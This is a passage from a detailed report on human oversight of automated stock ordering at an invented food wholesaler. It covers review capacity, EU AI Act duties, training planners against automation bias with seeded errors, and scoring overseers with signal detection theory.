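The Airbus comparison shows a useful option between full automation and manual work. Pilots can let the flight computer follow targets it has calculated from the flight plan, or they can enter a speed or altitude themselves and let the aircraft hold it. Similarly, a planner could enter a lead time of 47 days for one shipping route and let the system calculate every order on it. Pogna warns that aviation has mandatory certification and more predictable software, so its practices are suggestions for supply chains rather than rules.

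Pogna allows no level above 7, however well a proposal scores. Pogna argues that above that level people lose track of what the system is doing and can no longer intervene, so nobody is really accountable for its decisions. The thesis compares this step to the one between Levels 3 and 4 in SAE J3016, a standard for driving automation. At Level 3 a driver must be ready to take over, while at Level 4 the car has to handle its own failures.

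There is a good case against applying the ceiling to decisions that are fast, cheap and reversible. Suppose warehouse software chooses which of two identical pallets a forklift driver should fetch, 3,000 times a day. A bad choice wastes 20p of driving, and nobody would read 3,000 reports a day on such choices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and reserves human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible or new. The driving standard shows that removing the human fallback is a large change, but it doesn't settle the matter, because it includes Level 4 as a possible design.

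Small errors can add up, though, if nobody notices them:

total cost = cost per error × errors per day × days until someone notices

If a fault made all 3,000 choices wrong, the wholesaler would lose £600 a day, or £18,000 over 30 days. A supervisor who saw the average driving distance once a day would probably catch the fault on the first day. The pallet software therefore does not need a report on each decision, but it still needs a regular report on its overall results and a person who can switch it off.

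The wholesaler's ordering system raises the same issue. It passes on only the lines that its own rules flag, which is level 9 if the scale is applied to each line. That would be dangerous during panic buying, when those rules might flag nothing. To get the protection that level 7 is meant to provide, the wholesaler can keep a complete log, have people decide what goes into the daily summary, and check a random sample of unflagged lines.

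Read this way, the ceiling is sound for the system as a whole but too strict for each small decision. The evidence for the ceiling is thin, since it comes from interviews and focus groups rather than comparisons of results at different levels. Many companies still rely heavily on people. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields, which found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

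### How many orders five planners can check

Human review is useful only if the reviewers have time for it. Suppose each of the five planners can review 120 order lines a day, at three minutes each, which takes six hours. Together they see 600 of the 10,000 lines. Suppose also that 1% of all lines are wrong and that a planner recognises 70% of the wrong lines they look at. Then

errors caught = wrong lines × share of them that planners see × share they recognise

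If planners review lines at random, they see about six of the 100 wrong lines and catch about four. If the system flags 600 lines for review and 50 of the wrong ones are among them, planners catch 35.

| Situation | Wrong lines | Wrong lines reviewed | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% wrong, random review | 100 | 6 | 4 |
| 1% wrong, flagging finds half | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| 20% wrong, perfect flagging | 2,000 | 600 | 420 |

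Hiring more people is a poor substitute for flagging lines for review. Catching half of the errors by random review would take 60 people, because the planners would have to check about 7,140 lines a day.

Random review might do more harm than good. If planners also spoil 2% of the correct lines they review, they spoil about 12 a day and catch only four errors, compared with 11 spoiled and 35 caught with flagging. Random review can't be the main defence, but a small random sample is still worthwhile because it shows what the flagging misses.

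The 70% figure is an assumption, and a company should measure its own instead of asking planners how well they do. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. The participants were confident but missed errors that had no visible symptoms, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

During a disruption, even perfect flagging isn't enough. If 20% of the lines are wrong, there are 2,000 errors, and the planners still have time to check only 600 lines. They catch at most 420 errors, and at least 1,580 wrong orders go out. Seventeen planners could check all 2,000 but would still miss 600.

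The wholesaler therefore needs rules that cover whole categories of orders. When the canal closes, one planner can change the lead time for every product on that route from 35 days to 47, or hold every order on it above £1,000. Either change takes a few minutes, however many lines it affects. The wholesaler should decide in advance who may apply such a rule, because there will be little time to decide while wrong orders are going out.

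### What review costs in practice

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human review AI systems need to reach a required reliability. Their cases were audits of patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Sixteen AI systems each audited the same 750 cases and stated how confident they were in every answer. Under the simplest policy, the organisation accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Its reliability is then

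reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each system's confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target, however, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. Given one of each, it was more confident in the correct answer about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 systems, how well a system's confidence made this distinction was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

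A system may not reduce human review if its confidence values don't separate its good answers from its bad ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and it met the target only when a person reviewed every case. People also have to review many more cases as the target rises. For a reliability of 85%, every system needed a person to check more than 90% of cases.

These figures depend on the assumption that reviewers get 90% of cases right, but Chatrath and colleagues did not measure reviewers' accuracy. If Sonnet 5's reviewers got only 70% right, overall reliability would fall by about six percentage points. The audits were also much harder than ordering tinned food, so the percentages don't apply to a wholesaler.

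The wholesaler could use the same method by taking past orders whose outcomes it knows, choosing a flagging rule on half of them, and counting how many errors the rule finds in the other half. It would have to repeat the test when its products or suppliers changed, as Chatrath and colleagues require when the mix of cases changes. A review rate that worked in ordinary weeks may be far too low during a disruption.

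### Turning levels into jobs

As the autonomy level rises, overseers shift from checking individual orders to overseeing the system as a whole. A planner at level 5 can catch a mistake in an order before it goes out, but planners at level 7 never see most orders, so many faults will show up only as a pattern over days or weeks, such as one supplier's goods always arriving late. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into a real-time layer for dealing with single outputs, a systemic layer for spotting patterns and changing the system, and a compliance layer for enforcing laws and contracts.

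For each layer, they recommend writing down the overseers' tasks, information, authority and responsibilities. At the wholesaler, the descriptions might begin like this:

| | Real-time | System-wide | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Five planners | A senior planner and a data analyst | An internal auditor |
| Task | Review flagged orders | Find recurring errors, set levels and flagging rules | Check limits, training and records |
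| Information | The order, why the system flagged it, stock, shipments, supplier news | Error rates by product and supplier, results of overrides, review workload | Logs of orders, approvals and stops |
| Authority | Change or hold an order, stop ordering for a product group | Lower any autonomy level, stop the whole system | Require a suspension until someone fixes a breach |
| Judged by | Errors caught and good orders left alone | Time taken to find a recurring fault | Breaches found and corrected |

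One person can work in more than one layer. A planner who corrects an order and reports that the same supplier caused three similar errors also contributes to system-wide oversight. The auditor should probably stay separate; otherwise, the people who set the limits would also check whether those limits were adequate.

Two overseers for the same task can be worse than one if each assumes that the other is checking. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their template to a hiring system where two people were both formally responsible. The wholesaler can avoid it by naming one planner for each product group and a deputy for absences.

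Targets can undermine a good job description. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets may reward people for accepting the system's output quickly. Enforcing the figure of 120 reviews a day would do this, because approving the order is the fastest way to finish a review. Limiting overrides, or requiring written justification only for overrides, also encourages planners to approve orders. A quota of overrides would instead lead planners to change good orders to meet it.

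Judging planners by outcomes is safer. Over a month, the wholesaler can count the errors they caught and missed in a sample, and check whether the types of override they used made money in a blocking test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests tracking approvals per hour, time spent on each review, and how often overseers override or escalate. These numbers can show that planners have too much to review. If the average review falls from three minutes to 20 seconds in a busy week, the company should shorten the queue or hold orders back before it questions anyone's diligence.

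The job also has to be bearable. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four groups of psychologists and computer scientists, who oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds an answer, which is close to what the wholesaler's planners would have if they checked every line. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases, and they wanted a clear role and contact with other overseers. The workshops recorded what people experienced and wanted, so they don't establish which approach catches more errors.

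### Blame without control

A person can be officially responsible for a system without being able to control it. Suppose a manager requires a planner to approve 2,000 lines a day, including the mistaken order for 1,400 cases. The log shows that the planner approved the order, but not that the planner had 14 seconds to check it or that the screen left out the usual quantity. The company concludes that the planner was careless and doesn't change the system or the workload.

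The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it. Gaube and colleagues describe a related danger, in which oversight looks like human control but gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm.

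Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions, summarised by Faas and colleagues, that a company can use to check whether an overseer has real control. Overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (for example, they aren't exhausted), and the motivation to do the job well. The planner with 2,000 approvals a day can reject an order but doesn't have the time or information to know when to do so. If a condition isn't met, the responsibility belongs to whoever could have met it, such as the manager who set the workload.

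Unfair blame also makes oversight worse. Planners will hold back good orders if their manager blames them for every missed error, and will approve almost anything if the manager blames them whenever an override turns out badly. After an incident, the company should therefore reconstruct what the planner saw, how long they had and what they were allowed to do. The log has to record these details along with the planner's decision.

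Reviewers are still responsible for their own negligence. For example, a planner who had only ten flagged orders to check, a clear warning and a free afternoon is responsible for approving the wrong one.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that supply AI systems and for those that use them ("deployers"). An amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new wording. The main provisions for a company that oversees automated decisions are Articles 4, 14 and 26.

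Article 4 already applies to all AI systems, including low-risk ones. Companies must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate or use these systems, taking into account what the staff already know and how they will use the system. The old version required companies to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The new one makes clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level for any individual, though doing nothing would still breach the article.

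The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs. A wholesaler in the EU that forecasts sales with machine learning would therefore have to train its planners under Article 4. A fixed ordering formula probably falls outside the definition.

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Ordinary stock ordering is generally not high-risk, because it isn't among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and isn't normally a safety component of a regulated product. Software that manages the planners can be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI that allocates tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance.

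Suppose the wholesaler's AI sends each flagged order to the planner responsible for that product. The AI wouldn't be high-risk on those grounds, because the assignment doesn't depend on anyone's behaviour or traits. It could be high-risk if it instead sent the hardest orders to the planners who had made the fewest mistakes. An AI tool that scored planners on their overrides could also be high-risk.

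Leaving the final decision to a manager may not change this. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines interpret the employment category broadly. Under the draft, human involvement counts only as evidence that the AI performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves on work a person has already completed. This exception does not apply if the system profiles individuals.

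For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override a decision and stop the system safely. The measures must suit the risk and the level of autonomy, but the article does not specify what share of decisions people must review. It sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

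The European Commission's *Article 26*, a copy that predates the July amendment, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer with no power to intervene would not meet that standard. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives.

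Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including employment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts or medical devices. A private company whose system is in service before the relevant date has these duties only if the system's design later changes significantly.

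## Training people to catch wrong outputs

Planners with the time to review an order and the authority to change it can still fail to notice that it is wrong. Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether training helps. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But in earlier experiments that Manzey helped run, one kind of training made a large difference.

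### Letting trainees see the system fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The simulation ran by itself until a valve or sensor failed. A software aid then raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and suggested a repair. The students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and recent readings, but they had to click on each one to see it.

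On the first day, the students learned to find faults without the aid. On the second, they all heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of them then trained with an aid that handled all ten practice faults correctly. The other half trained with an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them how many faults they had detected.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly but raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. For the last fault, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, and the training made no difference.

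Experiencing missed alarms had taught the students to check more readings when the aid was silent, but not to question its diagnoses. Just before a fault, they checked about 19 readings a minute, against 14 in the other group. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them more watchful when the aid was silent. Trainees seem to learn which function fails and keep trusting the others.

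The aid also raised no alarm for the thirteenth fault. This time, only 22% of the students who had only been warned missed it, nearly catching up with the others. They had learned from one real failure what the warning had not taught them. In training, this first failure does no harm. This advantage may matter more at the wholesaler than in the simulation, because a planner who approves a wrong order for coconut milk may not see the consequences for 35 days and may never connect them with that approval.

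*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a larger experiment, which tested how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses in a newer version of the simulation. The students first had to pass a test of finding faults by hand. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before it gave a wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that last diagnosis.

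| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference in the totals is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of it comes from the shorter session. After 20 correct diagnoses, the two groups differed by one student. The numbers are too small to show that the benefit wears off, but they are a reason not to rely on one bad experience on the first day of a course.

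These results can be reconciled with the review. Instructions alone did fail, as the review concluded, since every student in both experiments had heard a warning. Experiencing failures reduced errors but did not eliminate them, so training did not prevent automation bias, as the review also said. But the review's wording leaves out how much errors fell when the failure in the test resembled the one in training. Both experiments trained and tested students in a simulation on the same day, so they can't show whether the effect would last for months in a real job.

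### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

A planner who opens all the right records may still approve a wrong order. In the first of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 18 students followed an automated aid's wrong diagnosis. Seven had skipped some of the necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid.

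The students who caught the error spent longer on the contradictory readings than on ordinary ones, while those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students who missed it kept checking the readings but had stopped paying attention to what they saw. A record of which screens a planner opened is therefore poor evidence that the planner checked the order.

Students also checked less when checking took more effort. They checked nearly everything when it took a click or two, but less when a complicated fault required them to operate the controls and watch the effect, especially if they used the most automated version of the aid. The wholesaler could likewise expect staff to check less when checking involves phoning the shipping company.

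### What reviewers do with an AI's answer

Newer studies of people reviewing language model output find a similar problem. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small language model, was least confident. People recruited online answered 28.4% of them correctly without help. When they saw the model's two most likely answers with short explanations, they answered 38.3% correctly, slightly more than the model's 37.7%.

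Seeing the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had right, where they needed help least, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had wrong, which could be chance. The test had only 122 questions, so it could have missed a modest real benefit. Still, people tended to settle on the first answer they saw and discount the second, even when the second was right. The participants weren't experts in the subjects, and Xu and colleagues note that experts might do better.

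Expertise seems to help a little. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with labels from an AI. When the label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the wrong labels misled people who might otherwise have answered correctly.

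In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They were also reluctant to act on their doubts, changing their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. Training has to teach overseers to act on errors as well as notice them.

Reviewers who have a detailed record of the system's steps still need to check the result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a log of an AI agent's actions. Showing the steps more prominently gave reviewers useful context but could also give them a reason to trust a bad result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a programming agent, some participants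 misread the evidence that showed the defect. In a preliminary study with 12 people, users realised only afterwards that they had accepted plausible work without evaluating it properly.

### Deciding before seeing the system's order

Planners can limit the system's influence by reaching their own answer first. The planner sees the sales, stock and shipments for coconut milk, enters a quantity, and only then sees the system's proposal. If the two differ, the planner has a specific discrepancy to explain.

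*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 people gave an answer, rated their confidence on a five-point scale and then saw an AI's different answer. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence. Someone with an even chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. The pattern held after the analysis allowed for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence may make people less likely to accept good advice as well as bad. The analysis was exploratory and did not compare answering first with seeing the AI's answer from the start.

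Deciding first also makes reliance easier to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes when a person's first answer differs from the AI's and one of the two is right. In the coconut milk example, suppose the 560 cases at sea are lost, so that the correct order is 700 cases:

| Planner's first answer | System's order | Planner's final order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
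| 700 | 140 | 700 | Rightly kept own answer |
| 700 | 140 | 140 | Relied too much on the system |
| 140 | 700 | 700 | Rightly accepted the system's answer |
| 140 | 700 | 140 | Wrongly kept own answer |

If both start at 140, the planner's approval reveals nothing about reliance, because the planner would have ordered 140 anyway.

Working out an order first slows planners down. If it adds two minutes to each three-minute review, a planner gets through 72 lines a day instead of 120, and the five planners together review 360 instead of 600. They would catch fewer errors unless deciding first greatly improved their judgment.

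The wholesaler could use this method only for the 20 most expensive lines on each planner's list. Those would take 100 minutes and leave time for 86 ordinary reviews, so the team would still get through 530 lines a day. A quicker version asks the planner for a rough range, such as 100 to 200 cases, before the order appears. This would add 20 seconds a line and reduce each planner's daily total from 120 lines to 108. The planner would catch an order for 1,400 cases but not one for 190 that should have been 140.

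Deciding before seeing the system's output is probably most useful in training, where time matters less and the instructor knows the right answer. Trainees who write down their own quantity first can't persuade themselves afterwards that they would have spotted the system's error.

### Choosing planners and teaching them the system's blind spots

The invented wholesaler already has five planners, so selection matters mainly when it hires another or decides who will review the most expensive orders. Experience of ordering is worth looking for, given the tutors' modest advantage in *AI Knows Best?*, but neither experience nor a candidate's opinion of their own ability is enough. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found 16 questionnaires on AI literacy, only three of which tested what people could do. Someone can know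 that AI systems make mistakes and still fail to catch one under time pressure. The wholesaler would learn more by giving each candidate 20 past orders to review, some of them wrong.

The course can begin with the inputs to an order. For each one, planners need to know where the number comes from, how old it is and how the order would change if it were wrong. The system might take sales from last night's records but use a lead time that someone typed in two years ago. It might count a shipment as at sea because the supplier confirmed it, without any information about the ship. A 12-day error in the lead time changes the coconut milk order by 240 cases, while a lost shipment changes it by 560.

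Planners also need a list of what the system never receives, such as suppliers' emails and news of a strike. An instructor can ask where they would find each item and have them look it up during the course. If a check requires a phone call, the planners should make the call in training, because people tend to skip these checks.

Without this knowledge, overseers may redo the system's work, as most participants did at first in Faas and colleagues' grading workshops. Some later focused on tests with zero or full marks and on unusual answers, because they expected the AI to be weaker there. A planner could similarly start by checking orders of zero, orders at the system's maximum, and products unlike the rest of the range.

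### Practising on several kinds of error

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers train on cases known to be wrong. The experiments with the life-support system suggest that these cases should cover every important way the system can fail. For example, if all the practice errors are absurdly large orders, planners will learn to spot only large orders.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for testing judgments about AI output that can also be used to create practice cases. The instructor works out the correct answer independently, saves it, and then changes one thing. The trainee has to recalculate the result from the inputs and identify where it goes wrong. Because only one thing has changed, the instructor can tell whether the trainee found the real error or objected for some other reason. There are no results yet from using the procedure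 to train overseers.

For coconut milk, the instructor might start with the correct order for 140 cases and prepare these versions:

| What has happened | System's order | Correct response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone mistyped last week's sales | 1,400 | Change to 140 | Sales for earlier weeks |
| The shipment is lost, but the system still counts it | 140 | Change to 700 | Notice from the shipping company |
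| Delivery now takes 47 days, but the system uses 35 | 140 | Change to 380 | Dates of recent deliveries |
| The product was out of stock for half of last month, and the system takes this for weak demand | 0 | Change to 140 | Daily stock records |
| Someone marked the product as discontinued, so no order or warning appears | None | Order 140 | Current product list |
| The shipment is lost, and the system knows | 700 | Leave alone | Shipping notice and stock records agree |
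| Nothing unusual | 140 | Leave alone | All records agree |

In the out-of-stock case, the system has halved its forecast to ten cases a day. The formula then gives 10 × 42 + 160 − 300 − 560 = −280, so the system orders nothing. It might add the explanation "demand has fallen", which is equivalent to a wrong diagnosis. The discontinued product is equivalent to a missed alarm, because nothing appears on the screen for planners to review. They can find it only by comparing the orders with a list of the products that should be there.

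The instructor can ask trainees to write down what they expect a record to contain before they open it, so that they are less likely to look at it without taking it in. A trainee who has written "560 cases at sea" is more likely to stop at a notice saying the containers are lost. Trainees should then state which record contradicts the order and by how much. An answer such as "looks too low" isn't enough, even if the order is too low.

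Bahner and colleagues gave feedback after each of three 20-minute practice sessions. The wholesaler could do much the same by giving trainees a short set of cases, discussing every mistake, and then giving them a new set. It should repeat each kind of error on different products, since trainees may otherwise remember only that a particular product, such as coconut milk, had an error.

### Practising leaving correct orders alone

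A course full of failures can make people distrust a good system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times. Participants could then bid to use it on new tasks, earning $0.50 each time it succeeded. Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

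Lower bids were reasonable in that experiment because the failures were the best evidence people had about the tool, but they would be a mistake in a course where the instructor has chosen the failures. If 30% of the practice orders are wrong and only 1% of real ones are, planners who generalise from the course will interfere far too often. The instructor should tell planners the real error rate at the start and end of the course.

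Some people may need this training more than others. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people who believed that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work at all lost more trust after it made an error. The findings on missed alarms and wrong diagnoses suggest teaching them that the system can be unreliable about shipments and still be reliable about last week's sales.

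The course should also include correct orders that look wrong, such as the one for 700 cases in the table. If every strange order in the course is an error, trainees can get full marks by changing whatever looks strange. The instructor should spend as much time on a correct order that a trainee wrongly changed as on an error that they missed. The trainee should see the likely result of the wrong change, such as 560 cases too few and four weeks of empty shelves.

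### A test before sign-off

Before planners review real orders alone, they should take a test on cases they have not seen. The invented wholesaler uses 100 order lines, which take five hours at three minutes each. Twenty are wrong, with four of each of the five kinds of error in the table. The other 80 are correct, but 16 of these look odd. To pass, a planner must do all of the following:

- catch at least 14 of the 20 errors, including at least two of each kind;
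- change no more than four of the 80 correct lines;
- catch every order for ten times the usual quantity.

The separate conditions prevent a strong result in one area from hiding a dangerous weakness in another. Peh and colleagues describe a similar problem in clinical examinations. In data from one medical school, many candidates with high overall marks had missed actions essential to patient safety.

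They also recommend testing whether someone without the skill could pass by using the easiest strategy. A planner who approves everything gets 80 of the 100 lines right, so a pass mark of 75% would be useless. This planner fails under the wholesaler's rules because they catch no errors. Another easy strategy is to change everything that looks odd. If eight of the 20 errors look odd, the planner catches those eight but spoils 16 good orders, and fails on both counts.

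Time should not count towards the test result because, as Peh and colleagues point out, someone who passes on an AI's output without reading it will always be the fastest. The wholesaler can still record how long the test takes, because a planner who needs ten minutes for each line will not get through the daily queue.

Twenty errors are enough for a rough judgment. A planner who normally catches half of all errors would catch at least 14 by luck about 6% of the time, and one who normally catches 80% would catch fewer than 14 about 9% of the time. With four errors of each kind, the test can show that a planner misses one kind entirely, but it can't rank planners on a single kind, such as late shipments. Peh and colleagues note that people's results on work tasks depend heavily on which tasks they get, so a borderline result calls for more cases.

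*Known Good, Known Bad* compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to audit. The wholesaler could do the same by putting half of the test lines in an ordinary-looking queue and presenting the other half with the words "find the errors". A planner who catches 80% of the errors when told to find them but only 50% in the ordinary queue knows how to find errors but doesn't routinely look for them.

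The other addition is a short interview, with the system switched off, in which planners explain their own decisions. Peh and colleagues cite a study in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code passed every test. A planner who changed 140 to 700 should be able to explain how they arrived at the extra 560.

The wholesaler should replace cases once planners start discussing them, and repeat the test when it changes the software. A new version may no longer make some of the old errors and may make new ones that nobody has practised catching.

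### Seeded errors in daily work

A pass shows what planners can do when they expect errors, but on most days they will see very few. In the earlier example, the system's flagging rules find half of the 100 wrong lines, which leaves 50 among the 9,400 unflagged lines. A planner who checks ten unflagged lines a day would find an error about once a month, even if they never missed one.

People searching for something tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. After hundreds of searches that turn up nothing, they become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. Airport security faces this problem because very few bags contain a weapon. Screening software therefore inserts images of fake threats into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, and screeners then find out whether they caught each one. This gives screeners practice and lets the airport measure their performance.

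A company can do the same for overseers with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs to train or test staff. The wholesaler might add one to each planner's unflagged sample every other day, so that a planner would see about 11 errors a month there instead of about one. The seeded errors should include every kind covered in the course, because practice with one kind may not help with the others.

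A seeded error must never become a real order. The software stores the correct order separately and sends it to the supplier, whatever the planner does with the seeded version. It also keeps the false figures out of the stock records and sales history, where they could distort later forecasts. As soon as the planner decides, the screen shows that the line was a test and what was wrong with it.

Planners should know that the wholesaler seeds errors, but not when. They also need a rule to treat every suspicious line as real. Otherwise, someone will eventually see an order for 1,400 cases and assume it is a test. The wholesaler should stop seeding errors during a declared disruption, because planners will have enough real ones to deal with.

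### Scoring an overseer

Suppose the wholesaler scores one planner on 1,000 lines, of which 20 are seeded errors and 980 are orders it has since confirmed as correct. It excludes real errors because a planner who corrected one would otherwise appear to have wrongly changed a correct order.

| | Planner changed it | Planner left it alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded error | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct line | 49 | 931 | 980 |
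| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Three figures follow from the table:

hit rate = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

false intervention rate = 49 ÷ 980 = 5%

share of interventions that were right = 12 ÷ 61 ≈ 20%

The planner left 95% of the correct lines alone, but only one intervention in five was right. Correct lines outnumbered errors by 49 to one, so 5% of them was more than all the errors combined. If 200 of the 1,000 lines had been wrong, the same planner would have caught 120 errors and wrongly changed 40 correct lines, making three interventions in four right. The hit rate and the false intervention rate are therefore better than the share of interventions that were right for comparing planners whose queues contain different shares of errors.

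The percentage of lines handled correctly would be a misleading score. This planner handled 943 of the 1,000 lines correctly, or 94.3%, but someone who approved every line would have scored 98% without catching any of the errors.

The planner's work was worthwhile only if the 12 catches saved more than the 49 false interventions lost, so the average catch must be worth more than about four times (49 ÷ 12) the average loss from a spoiled order. That is plausible if the planner catches orders for 1,400 cases and the false interventions change orders from 140 cases to 150. It's much less likely if the errors caught are small and the planner keeps cancelling good orders.

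A high hit rate can reflect either skill or a readiness to change things. Peh and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone tells two kinds of case apart. It converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, written z, and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false intervention rate)

For this planner, d′ = 0.25 − (−1.64) ≈ 1.9. A second planner catches 16 of the 20 errors but changes 147 of the 980 correct lines. Those rates are 80% and 15%, so d′ = 0.84 − (−1.04) ≈ 1.9 again. The two planners are about equally good at telling a wrong order from a right one, and the second catches more errors only because they intervene more readily. More practice with the evidence might raise either planner's d′. If the second planner's changes cost more than they save, they also need to see what happened to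 the good orders.

A score based on 20 seeded errors is imprecise. With 12 catches, the planner's true hit rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. If the planner kept catching the same share over 60 seeded errors, the range would narrow to 47% to 71%. The wholesaler shouldn't use one month's results to rank its five planners or set their pay.

Pooled scores are more precise, and the wholesaler can use them to correct the earlier estimate that the planners catch 35 of the 50 errors among 600 flagged lines and spoil 11 good orders. If the whole team performed like the planner in the table, it would catch 30 errors and spoil about 28 good orders. The wholesaler would then have to consider whether to flag fewer lines and give the planners longer to check each one.

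The results for each kind of error show where to act. If one planner misses lost shipments and the others catch them, that planner needs more practice with shipping records. If all five miss them, the wholesaler should first check whether the review screen shows the shipping company's notices.

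## Keeping manual skills and developing future overseers

Seeded errors give planners practice at spotting wrong orders, but very little at planning without the system. Experienced planners may lose that ability because they no longer use it (deskilling). New planners may never acquire it, because the system now does the work their predecessors learned on. Bainbridge foresaw both problems in 1983. They need different remedies, since a planner who placed orders by hand for ten years may only need refresher practice, while a new one needs to learn the skill from the start.

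### Doctors who used AI to find polyps

The most direct evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from medicine, and it is disputed. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. They switched the software on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

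In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

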